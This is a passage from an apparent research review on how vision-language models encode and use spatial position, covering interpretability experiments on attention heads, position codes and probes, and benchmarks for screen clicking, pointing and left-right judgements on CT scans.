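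The ten most important attention heads for naming objects and the ten for locating them had two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among the top 50, the overlap was 20 heads in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this overlap limited and conclude that the two tasks rely on largely distinct heads. But two random sets of 50 heads out of 1,024 would share about 2.4 on average (50 × 50/1,024). An overlap of 20 is about eight times that, so the tasks share many important heads, though each also uses others.

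The researchers also switched heads off, starting with the most important. Switching off the naming heads greatly lowered the locating score, while switching off unimportant heads had little effect. They infer that the model identifies the object first and then works out its extent. In a separate test, they blocked attention to the object's tokens in a few layers at a time. Both tasks depended on the earlier layers, and locating also depended on some later ones.

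This order makes sense because a model has to match the word "dog" to part of the picture before it can draw a box there. It would also explain why models so often name an object they cannot locate, since the second step can fail after the first succeeds. But the head-removal test measured only locating, so removing the locating heads might harm naming just as much. Removing the naming heads also removes many heads that both tasks use.

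### Mirroring the position code

Enhao Cui and colleagues studied where models get left and right by changing the encoder's position code and leaving every pixel alone. If the encoder's grid is W patches wide, with columns numbered from 0 to W − 1, they gave the patch in column w the code for column

w′ = W − 1 − w.

In a grid 20 patches wide, a cup in column 4 gets the code for column 15, and a plate in column 14 gets the code for column 5. A model that uses this code to tell left from right should answer as if the picture were flipped left to right.

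On 383 left-or-right questions from CV-Bench, the models mostly gave the same answers as when the picture itself was flipped. The table shows how often the answers matched.

| Model | Normal code (%) | Mirrored code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3 | 89.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8 | 84.3 |

The mirrored code had little effect on questions about above and below. It changed between 3% and 8% of the answers to those that the models got right on both the original and a flipped picture.

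The researchers point out that part of this result follows from how encoders work. An encoder treats a patch nearly the same way wherever it lies, apart from the position code, so mirroring the code is much like moving every patch to the opposite side. The experiment was still needed to show how far the final answer depends on the code, because the language model has its own information about the order of the tokens.

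That information mattered little for left and right. Mirroring the language model's numbering of the tokens, or their order in the sequence, changed fewer than 3% of the answers. The numbering test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL, whose calculations hardly depend on the column numbers, but the order test avoids this problem. But when the researchers removed the horizontal part of the encoder's code, accuracy on left and right fell to about 50%, which is chance.

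In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect comes almost entirely from four of the encoder's 32 layers. In these four, each patch can exchange information with the whole picture, while in the others it can do so only within a small window. Mirroring the code in the four layers changed 95.4% of the answers that the model had got right on both the original and the flipped picture, as many as mirroring it in all 32 layers. Mirroring it in the other 28 changed only 6.7%.

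### A shift that works almost as well

A second edit makes the high agreement less impressive. Cui and colleagues shifted the column codes by half the width of the grid, so that the two halves of the picture exchanged codes without being mirrored. This changed 78% to 84% of the answers that the models had got right on both the original and the flipped picture, compared with 83% to 95% for the mirror edit.

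When the model can answer only "left" or "right", any change in its answer is a switch to the other option, even if the edit has merely confused the model. The shift is also not a neutral comparison, because it often reverses the order of the objects. In the 20-column example, it gives the cup the code for column 14 and the plate the code for column 4.

The researchers therefore also rearranged the columns at random, for questions where they had located both objects. The share of answers that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the rearrangement reversed the objects' order than when it kept it, so the answer tends to follow the order in the code. But even rearrangements that kept the order changed between 17% and 44% of the answers, so disturbing the code also has a separate effect.

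What'sUp offers four options, so a confused model could also answer "on" or "under". The mirror still changed 72% to 95% of left-or-right answers to the opposite direction. In Qwen3-VL-4B, when random rearrangements changed an answer, the new answer was the opposite direction only 3% to 12% of the time.

### Errors that stay the same when the objects are swapped

Models still confuse left and right, even though the position code strongly affects their answers. Enhao Cui and colleagues examined the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B by swapping the two objects in each question. A model that places the cup to the left of the plate should place the plate to the right of the cup. But the models gave the same direction again for 64% to 93% of the questions they had got wrong.

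A model that had only reversed the picture would have changed its answer after the swap. If the answer stays the same, the model may have detected which side each object is on but failed to connect the direction to the object the question asks about. It may also have failed to locate the objects, or ignored the second object and answered from the first one's position in the picture. If the cup and plate are both in the left half, this last error produces "left" both times.

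Some of the errors come from a preference for one word. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 93% of the wrong left-or-right answers matched the model's answer to a blank image, compared with 63% of the correct ones. The swap test cannot tell the other explanations apart.

An experiment with SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on spatial tasks, suggests that the language model is at least part of the problem. Cui and colleagues combined SpatialLadder's language model with the original encoder, and this hybrid kept the whole gain in accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial questions. The reverse hybrid, with SpatialLadder's encoder and the original language model, was 4.1 points less accurate than the original model. SpatialLadder therefore seems to have improved because its language model makes better use of the information the encoder already provided. However, the experiment tested only one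 model, and the reverse hybrid may have done badly because its two parts had not trained together.

### Does the encoder lose the position?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues explain the source of position information differently. Using linear probes, they could barely recover a token's row and column at the end of the encoder but could recover them again in the language model, most clearly around layers 12 and 13 in LLaVA and layer 7 in InternVL. The tokens entering the language model kept a strong position signal mainly at the image's four corners. The researchers think the language model uses the corners to work out where each row ends and so rebuilds the layout from the sequence, without relying on the encoder's position information.

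| | Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Enhao Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 | Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 |
| Main task | Draw a box | Choose left or right |
| Change to the token order | Random shuffle | Mirror image |
| Main evidence on position | Whether a probe can read the exact row and column | Whether the answer changes when the code does |

The choice of models probably explains only part of the disagreement, since InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 use the same type of encoder. The measures differ more than the models do. A probe may fail to identify one of 24 columns even though the same vectors clearly separate the left side from the right. A linear probe also finds only information in a simple form, while the language model may be able to use more complicated forms.

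The tasks also differ because drawing a box requires exact coordinates, unlike answering left or right. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Enhao Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's boxes often follow the encoder's code too. When they mirrored the code, the model drew the same box as for a truly flipped picture in 57% of 131 RefCOCO items, compared with 4% when the code was normal.

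A random shuffle moves tokens and also separates neighbouring ones, so it may prevent the model from outlining an object even if the tokens still carry a rough position. Mirroring the token order would do less damage. If LLaVA or InternVL3.5 then drew its boxes on the opposite side of the picture, that would be good evidence that the model gets position from the token order.

### Three squares in a row

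Another study found evidence that the encoder's output contains the positions of objects. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Kelly Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, mostly on simple pictures of three objects in a row or column. They trained linear probes on the tokens entering the language model to identify which of the three places an object occupied, and the probes were almost always right. Unlike the probe that Liao and colleagues checked with a grey image, these probes could not have used the wording of the question, because the tokens did not yet contain any information from it.

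This is consistent with the faded signal that Schaumlöffel and colleagues found, because choosing among three well-separated places is much easier than reading an exact row and column. The probes also recovered an object's position from tokens of empty background in the same vertical strip as the object.

The researchers then traced how Qwen2-VL-7B uses position to find a colour. For example, one picture might show red, green and blue squares, with a question about the first square. A second picture might have a black square in third place, with a question about that square. The researchers copied the vector at the last word of the second question into the model's run on the first picture, one layer at a time.

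Copying the vector in the first 20 layers had no effect, and the model still answered "red". Copying it in the next three layers changed the answer to "blue", the colour of the third square in the first picture, so the vector must have carried the position "third" but not yet a colour. Copying it in the last five layers changed the answer to "black", so by then the vector carried the colour.

The model thus determined the object's place before its identity, the reverse of the order that Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose for drawing a box. Here the model was given a position and had to identify the object there, whereas to draw a box it is given an object's name and has to locate it. The order of the steps may depend on which of the two the question supplies.

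Kelly Cui and colleagues also found a second, weaker representation of position inside the language model, which matters mainly when the encoder's signal is damaged. Enhao Cui and colleagues found something similar. After they removed the encoder's horizontal code, each model still answered only about 45 questions correctly for both the original and the flipped picture. Mirroring the order and numbering of the tokens then changed about 30% of those answers.

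Strengthening the encoder's position signal corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers on COCO-spatial. When there are only two options, any strong disturbance will correct some errors, so the number of right answers that the change spoils matters just as much.

### Tests that hardly need the layout

Shuffling can also leave scores on spatial tests almost unchanged. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens, and its accuracy fell by only 2.7 points on GQA and 0.3 on CV-Bench's two-dimensional questions. They conclude that the model treats a picture largely as a "bag of tokens", without regard to order.

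Their next experiment suggests that the tests are also part of the problem. They retrained the model with fewer visual tokens, reducing the 576 tokens to as few as one, the average of them all. Even with that single token, scores on three benchmarks fell by at most 8.5 points. An averaged token has no order, so most of the score on these benchmarks does not depend on the language model knowing the layout. According to Enhao Cui and colleagues, a later version of the study found that shuffling the tokens sharply reduced accuracy on drawings that offer no way to answer without the layout. LLaVA's boxes also depend on token order, so the model does use order when a task requires it.

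Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the visual vectors, which are usually 10 to 100 times as long as word vectors and, they think, obscure the position signal. Rescaling the visual vectors in a retrained model raised accuracy on a set of simple drawings from 56.6% to 59.3%. Their explanation is probably incomplete, because LLaVA's language model already rescales every vector before computing attention.

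Adding vectors from earlier layers of the encoder raised accuracy further, to 64.8%. This larger gain fits the finding that information about position weakens towards the end of LLaVA's encoder.

### Position attached to a word

Once the language model has a position, it seems to attach it to the word for the object. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, studied this in 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They placed pictures of objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid and recorded the vector for the object's name in the question. For an object o in cell (i, j), call this vector φ(o, i, j), and let φ̄(o) be its average over all 16 cells. The contribution of the cell is then

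Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)].

Subtracting the object's average removes the information about its identity from the vector and leaves what changes with position. The researchers then shifted the position part of the vectors for words in COCO-spatial questions in the direction most likely to reverse the answer. In the median model, this reversed about 65% of the answers, while random changes of the same size reversed about 30%. The position vectors therefore affect the answer, though some of the reversals came from disturbing the model at all.

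Kang and colleagues also used the vectors to find where errors begin. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B, wrong answers tended to coincide with wrong positions in the words' vectors, so the mistake had usually happened before the model turned positions into an answer.

To examine an earlier stage, the researchers blurred either the object or other parts of the picture. LLaVA's wrong answers depended less on the object and more on other parts of the picture than its right answers did, which suggests that it had detected the object poorly. Llama showed no such difference, so its errors may arise later, when position passes from the visual tokens to the word. If so, different models lose position at different stages. The researchers call these conclusions preliminary, and both tests compare groups of right and wrong answers without tracing any single error from beginning to end.

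### From a quadrant to an answer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, used a location-only question, which asks which quadrant of the picture contains a named object. They studied ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each quadrant q, they averaged the vectors for the object's name to obtain C(q). They then pushed the vector h for a new object towards a different quadrant:

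h ← h + α[C(target) − C(true)],

where α sets the strength of the push. They measured how often the answer changed to the target quadrant, minus how often it did so after a random push of the same size.

In the early layers, the push had almost no effect. In the middle layers, it moved 33% of Janus-Pro-7B's answers and 9% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's to the target, beyond what a random push achieved. A probe that finds position in an early layer therefore does not show that the model uses it there. Even at the best layer, most answers stayed the same, so this vector is probably only one of the ways position influences the answer.

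The effect was clearly present in all ten models when the prompt asked the model to describe where it saw the object, but it fell below one percentage point in eight of them when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step".

Wang and Xu describe this as reasoning in words blocking the position. But they measured the model's preference among the four answer letters immediately after the prompt, when a model told to reason would not normally give a letter. In three models, they let the model reason first and repeated the push just before the answer letter. The push again made the target letter more likely, so the position had not disappeared.

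The results for Janus show another limit of this measure. With the prompt about seeing the object, the push changed 40% of the model's immediate answers but left accuracy unchanged when it wrote full responses.

### Relations without boxes

A model may not need to locate two objects precisely to say how they are arranged. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 614 photographs from What'sUp. The researchers replaced the tokens covering one of the two objects with an average token, then asked the model for both objects' bounding boxes and the relation between them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The target is the object whose position the question is about, and the reference is the other object.

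| Tokens replaced | Target's box (%) | Reference's box (%) | Relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and a ring around it | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and a ring around it | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model needs only a rough layout, not precise boxes, to identify a relation. The results fit this, but they don't show that the model worked out the relation from the rough positions of both objects. In a photograph framed around two objects, a plate on the right suggests that the cup is on the left, so the model can infer the answer from the remaining object. The strips that Kelly Cui and colleagues found also suggest that background tokens may still carry the missing object's position.

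The study's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B add no evidence for this argument. The model's accuracy on relations was 24.8% with all tokens in place, no better than guessing among four options, so removing tokens could hardly lower it.

The researchers also patched attention heads, much as Schaumlöffel and colleagues did. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the 50 heads most important for drawing boxes included only three of the 50 most important for judging relations, but 15 of those most important for naming objects. The two studies used different photographs and prompts, so the comparison is rough, but drawing a box around an object may have more in common with recognising it than with judging its relation to another object. If so, training a model to draw better boxes might not make it better at telling left from right.

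### Retraining with other encoders

If the encoder's design or the position codes cause the weakness, retraining the model with different ones should reduce it. In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) argue that CLIP-style encoders and flattening images into a sequence both harm spatial reasoning. In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), the same team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with four different encoders, keeping the language model and training data the same. They also trained a version of each with a two-dimensional position code, which gives the language model separate row and column numbers for every visual token.

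The table gives scores on VSR (where guessing would score 50%), CV-Bench's two-dimensional questions, and CountBenchQA, a counting test. In each cell, the first number is for the ordinary code and the second is for the two-dimensional code.

| Encoder | VSR (%) | CV-Bench 2D (%) | CountBenchQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 / 57.2 | 49.0 / 44.3 | 46.8 / 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 54.9 / 57.7 | 41.2 / 42.5 | 58.1 / 48.3 |
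| SigLIP 2 | 52.7 / 56.5 | 44.2 / 41.5 | 53.2 / 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 56.2 / 60.3 | 46.6 / 43.2 | 73.9 / 71.9 |

Alam and colleagues conclude that the choice of encoder strongly affects spatial performance and that two-dimensional codes give mixed results. Their scores support the claim about encoders for counting, where AIMv2 is far ahead, but give it little support for relations, since all four encoders scored within four points of each other on VSR with the ordinary code. They also say AIMv2 had the best CV-Bench score among the LLaVA versions, but the CLIP version scored higher.

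The two-dimensional code raised the VSR score with every encoder, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, and lowered the counting score with every encoder. More than half of CV-Bench's two-dimensional questions are about counting, which may be why the code lowered three of the four scores there.

None of the changes brought LLaVA much above guessing on relations, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.1% on VSR in the same comparison. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, position codes and training data all differ from LLaVA's, so this comparison can't show which difference matters most. But changing the encoder and position codes while keeping LLaVA's training data was not enough to close the gap. Alam and colleagues also shrank every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, which may have hidden some of the benefit of a better encoder.

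All these experiments require access to a model's weights, so they cover only open models, mostly with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The largest, in Wang and Xu's study, has 32 billion. Several of the most detailed results come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that answers many spatial questions no better than chance. Nobody has published comparable experiments on GPT-5, which scores close to humans on What'sUp and may handle position differently.

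## Where a wrong location matters: screens and medical images

In most of the tests described so far, a wrong location only lowers the model's score. When a model operates software, the same error can make it click "Delete" instead of "Rename", and in a report on a scan it can put a tumour on the wrong side of the body. Tests based on such tasks also demand more precision than a choice among nine regions, because a button may cover less than a thousandth of the screen. But their results also depend on other abilities. A model may click in the wrong place because it planned the wrong step, could not read small text or did not know what an icon meant.

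### Choosing the button and clicking on it

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) separated deciding what to do on a website from finding the right button. In their system, SeeAct, GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a car rental site. A further step matches the description to one of the page's elements. Pages have about 500 to 600 elements on average.

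SeeAct completed 51.1% of 90 tasks on live websites when a person carried out the actions that GPT-4V described, and 37.8% when GPT-4V had to pick out the elements itself. The 12-task difference could be chance, but there was a similar gap on single steps on saved pages, where GPT-4V got 62% to 65% right with a person's help and 33% to 42% without. Still, almost half of the live tasks failed even when a person did the clicking, so poor planning seems to have caused more failures than picking the wrong element.

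The 37.8% also measures locating only indirectly, because GPT-4V chose from a list of elements written out as text and could match a button's name to its own description without knowing where the button was. Zheng and colleagues used a set of web tasks called Mind2Web. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Mind2Web later became much harder when it changed from choosing named elements to clicking by sight alone.

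Wrong picks also add up over a long task, and Zheng and colleagues found that a person's help made more difference on longer ones.

### ScreenSpot-Pro from 2025 to 2026

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can click the right target when no planning is needed. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, mostly from professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. Experienced users recorded the screenshots during their normal work and drew a box around each target. A model is right if its point, or the centre of its own box, falls inside the target box.

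The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, equivalent to a square about 76 pixels wide on a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. The microwave in the invented kitchen photograph covers 3.3% of its image.

The table shows how scores have risen. The first three scores come from Li and colleagues, and the fourth from *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), which describes a system that narrows its search in several steps. The next three come from OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last from LLM Reference's *ScreenSpot-Pro*, which quotes the developer, Liquid AI.

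| Date | System | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| January 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9 |
| January 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B, with GPT-4o guiding the search | 48.1 |
| October 2025 | GUI-Spotlight (7B) | 52.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with fewer safeguards | 87.3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7 |
| November 2026 | LFM3-VL-2B | 55.5 |

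Without tools, GPT-6 Astra missed only about 115 of the 1,581 targets. LFM3-VL-2B, a very small model, scored higher than GUI-Spotlight had a year earlier.

The 2025 results suggest that icons without text labels were part of what made the task hard. OS-Atlas-7B hit only 4.0% of them, compared with 28.1% of the targets that had a text label. An instruction such as "delete file or folder" does not describe the icon's appearance, so the model has to know it already. ScreenSpot-Pro therefore still tests knowledge of the software, although it excludes planning.

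Li and colleagues then cropped a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel square around the model's first answer and asked again. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 40.2% overall, reaching 55.7% for text and 15.1% for icons. Cropping adds no information about what an icon means, so many of the original errors must have come from the size of the screenshot. The low score for icons even after cropping suggests that the model often failed to work out which icon was meant.

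GPT-4o could almost never give usable coordinates for a click, but it raised OS-Atlas-7B's score to 48.1% by suggesting where to search. It could evidently describe roughly where a button was likely to be. Some of this ability may have come from knowledge of how software is usually laid out, for example that a "new" button tends to be near a "delete" button.

Planning and other skills probably limit the newest models on computer tasks more than clicking accuracy does. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of missed targets on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by two thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%. But the score on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole computer tasks, rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%. The comparison is rough, because a model that misses a button during a whole task can often try again.

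Other tests of how well models locate things still show a gap. Roboflow, a company that makes computer vision tools, tested GPT-6 Astra on reading text in images. At a low effort setting, the model scored 95.9% for transcribing text and 75.5% for locating it, though locations may be scored more strictly than transcriptions.

### Labels and patches instead of coordinates

Set-of-Mark, a 2023 method, works around the problem by using a program to divide the image into regions and draw a number or another mark on each. The model names the mark, and the program looks up its position. This turns locating into reading a label, so a model that cannot write coordinates can still select an object. A correct answer shows that the model can connect the object to its mark, but not that it could have given the position unaided.

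Numbered boxes worked poorly on web pages in 2024. When Zheng and colleagues drew them around the candidate elements, GPT-4V got 14% to 24% of the steps right, compared with 33% to 42% when it was given the candidates as a text list. They examined 100 cases in which it had described the right action but chosen the wrong element. In 54 of these, the element had no box or label, and GPT-4V made up a label instead of answering that none applied. In the other 46, it recognised the element inside its box but gave the wrong label. The model still had to work out which number belonged to which box, so the boxes had not removed the need for spatial judgement.

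GUI-Actor, a 2025 system for operating software, selects patches of the image instead of writing coordinates. MolmoPoint, a model built for pointing, also selects locations from the image's visual features. A model that works this way cannot confuse pixels with normalized coordinates, so a wrong answer is better evidence that it chose the wrong place.

However, the size of the patches limits the precision. If a screenshot were scaled to Gemma 3's input size, an average ScreenSpot-Pro target would be less than half as wide as the area covered by one visual token. A system that chose among such tokens would need another step to place the click within that area.

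### Pointing at objects and places

A model's point can be used to click on a screen or, as *PointRL* (2026) notes, to show a robot what to pick up. *PointArena* (2025) tests pointing with 982 questions about images, such as "Point to the leftmost tree in the image". A point is correct if it falls inside the target's outline, and if there are several targets, the model has to mark them all.

Molmo-72B, an open model trained to point, scored highest, 0.4 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored 29.5%. These scores understate how well the models could handle ordinary requests, because the researchers kept a question only if at most one of three models they tried had answered it correctly.

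Training seems to matter more than size. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 17.4%, and its successor Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on a public collection of pointing examples, scored 52.3%. The 72B version scored within 3% of the 7B version. The two generations also differ in other ways, so the pointing examples may not account for the whole gain.

The researchers also had a robot arm pick up and place objects at the points a model gave. They report that scores on the questions predict the robot's success, with an R² of 0.92. But this figure is based on only three sets of scores, from Molmo-7B, GPT-4o and a person. Three data points can easily lie close to a straight line, so the result is weak evidence that small differences in pointing scores matter in practice.

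Newer models still make large errors when they have to infer a position. In September 2026, *Contextual Observer Grounding* tested them on computer-generated rooms with sentences such as "The book was to the left of the bed." The book is usually missing from the picture, and the model has to mark where it would have been. Given a picture from the speaker's viewpoint, GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 0.189 of the picture's width, or about 97 pixels in a 512-pixel-wide picture. MolmoPoint-8B, which selects locations directly, did worse, with an average error of 0.237.

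When the models had to work out the viewpoint from up to 30 pictures of the home, the errors rose to 0.315 for GPT-5.4 and 0.294 for MolmoPoint-8B. Some error is unavoidable in this test, because "to the left of the bed" does not specify how far, while the answer key contains a single point. The scores therefore cannot measure how well the models point at objects they can see.

Asking a model to reason before answering can raise or lower its accuracy. In *Contextual Observer Grounding*, spelling out the steps from the speaker's viewpoint to the target reduced errors. In *PointArena*, where most targets are visible, prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step lowered its score from 46.8% to 30.9%.

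### Left and right on a scan

Medical images add another difficulty, because a model may rely on knowing where organs usually are. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,878 CT slices of the abdomen with yes-or-no questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" The models were told to answer from the image, not from anatomy. A program outlined the organs, and the centres of the outlines determined the correct answers. The researchers rotated and flipped the slices at random so that knowing the usual arrangement would not help. GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro all scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

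"Left" and "right" are ambiguous on a scan even when the image has not been flipped. By convention, radiologists view a slice with the patient's right side on the left of the picture. The liver is normally to the right of the stomach from the patient's point of view but to its left on the screen, so the question "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" has opposite answers depending on whose right is meant.

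Wolf and colleagues scored the left-or-right answers twice, once against the picture and once against normal anatomy.

| Model | Correct for the picture (%) | Correct for normal anatomy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 75.7 |
| Pixtral | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Janus Pro | 49.0 | 49.3 |

GPT-4o's answers mostly matched textbook anatomy and had almost no connection with the picture. The mirrored convention does not explain this, because if GPT-4o had looked at each slice and then swapped left and right, as a radiologist would, its answers would have been wrong for the picture nearly every time and it would have scored far below 50%.

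The researchers then put markers on the two organs. When the question still named the organs, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?", GPT-4o and Pixtral improved only slightly. When the question mentioned only the markers, as in "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o scored over 85%, and Pixtral scored over 75% with coloured dots. The slices and markers were the same, so the organ names must have made the models rely less on the image. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro did poorly even with markers on a blank white image, so their difficulty with relative position is not specific to medicine.

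The low scores on unmarked slices may also be due to a failure to recognise the organs, which Wolf and colleagues did not test separately. A model that cannot tell a kidney from a stomach on a CT slice can use little except its knowledge of anatomy. Using markers instead of organ names also removes this problem, because a letter is much easier to find than an organ.

All four models are now old, and newer ones locate small targets much better than GPT-4o, which scored near zero on ScreenSpot-Pro. But better localization may not remove a prior about where organs usually are. This prior gives the right answer for most patients but the wrong one when organs are elsewhere, for example after surgery, when a tumour has displaced an organ, or in situs inversus, where the organs are mirrored from birth.
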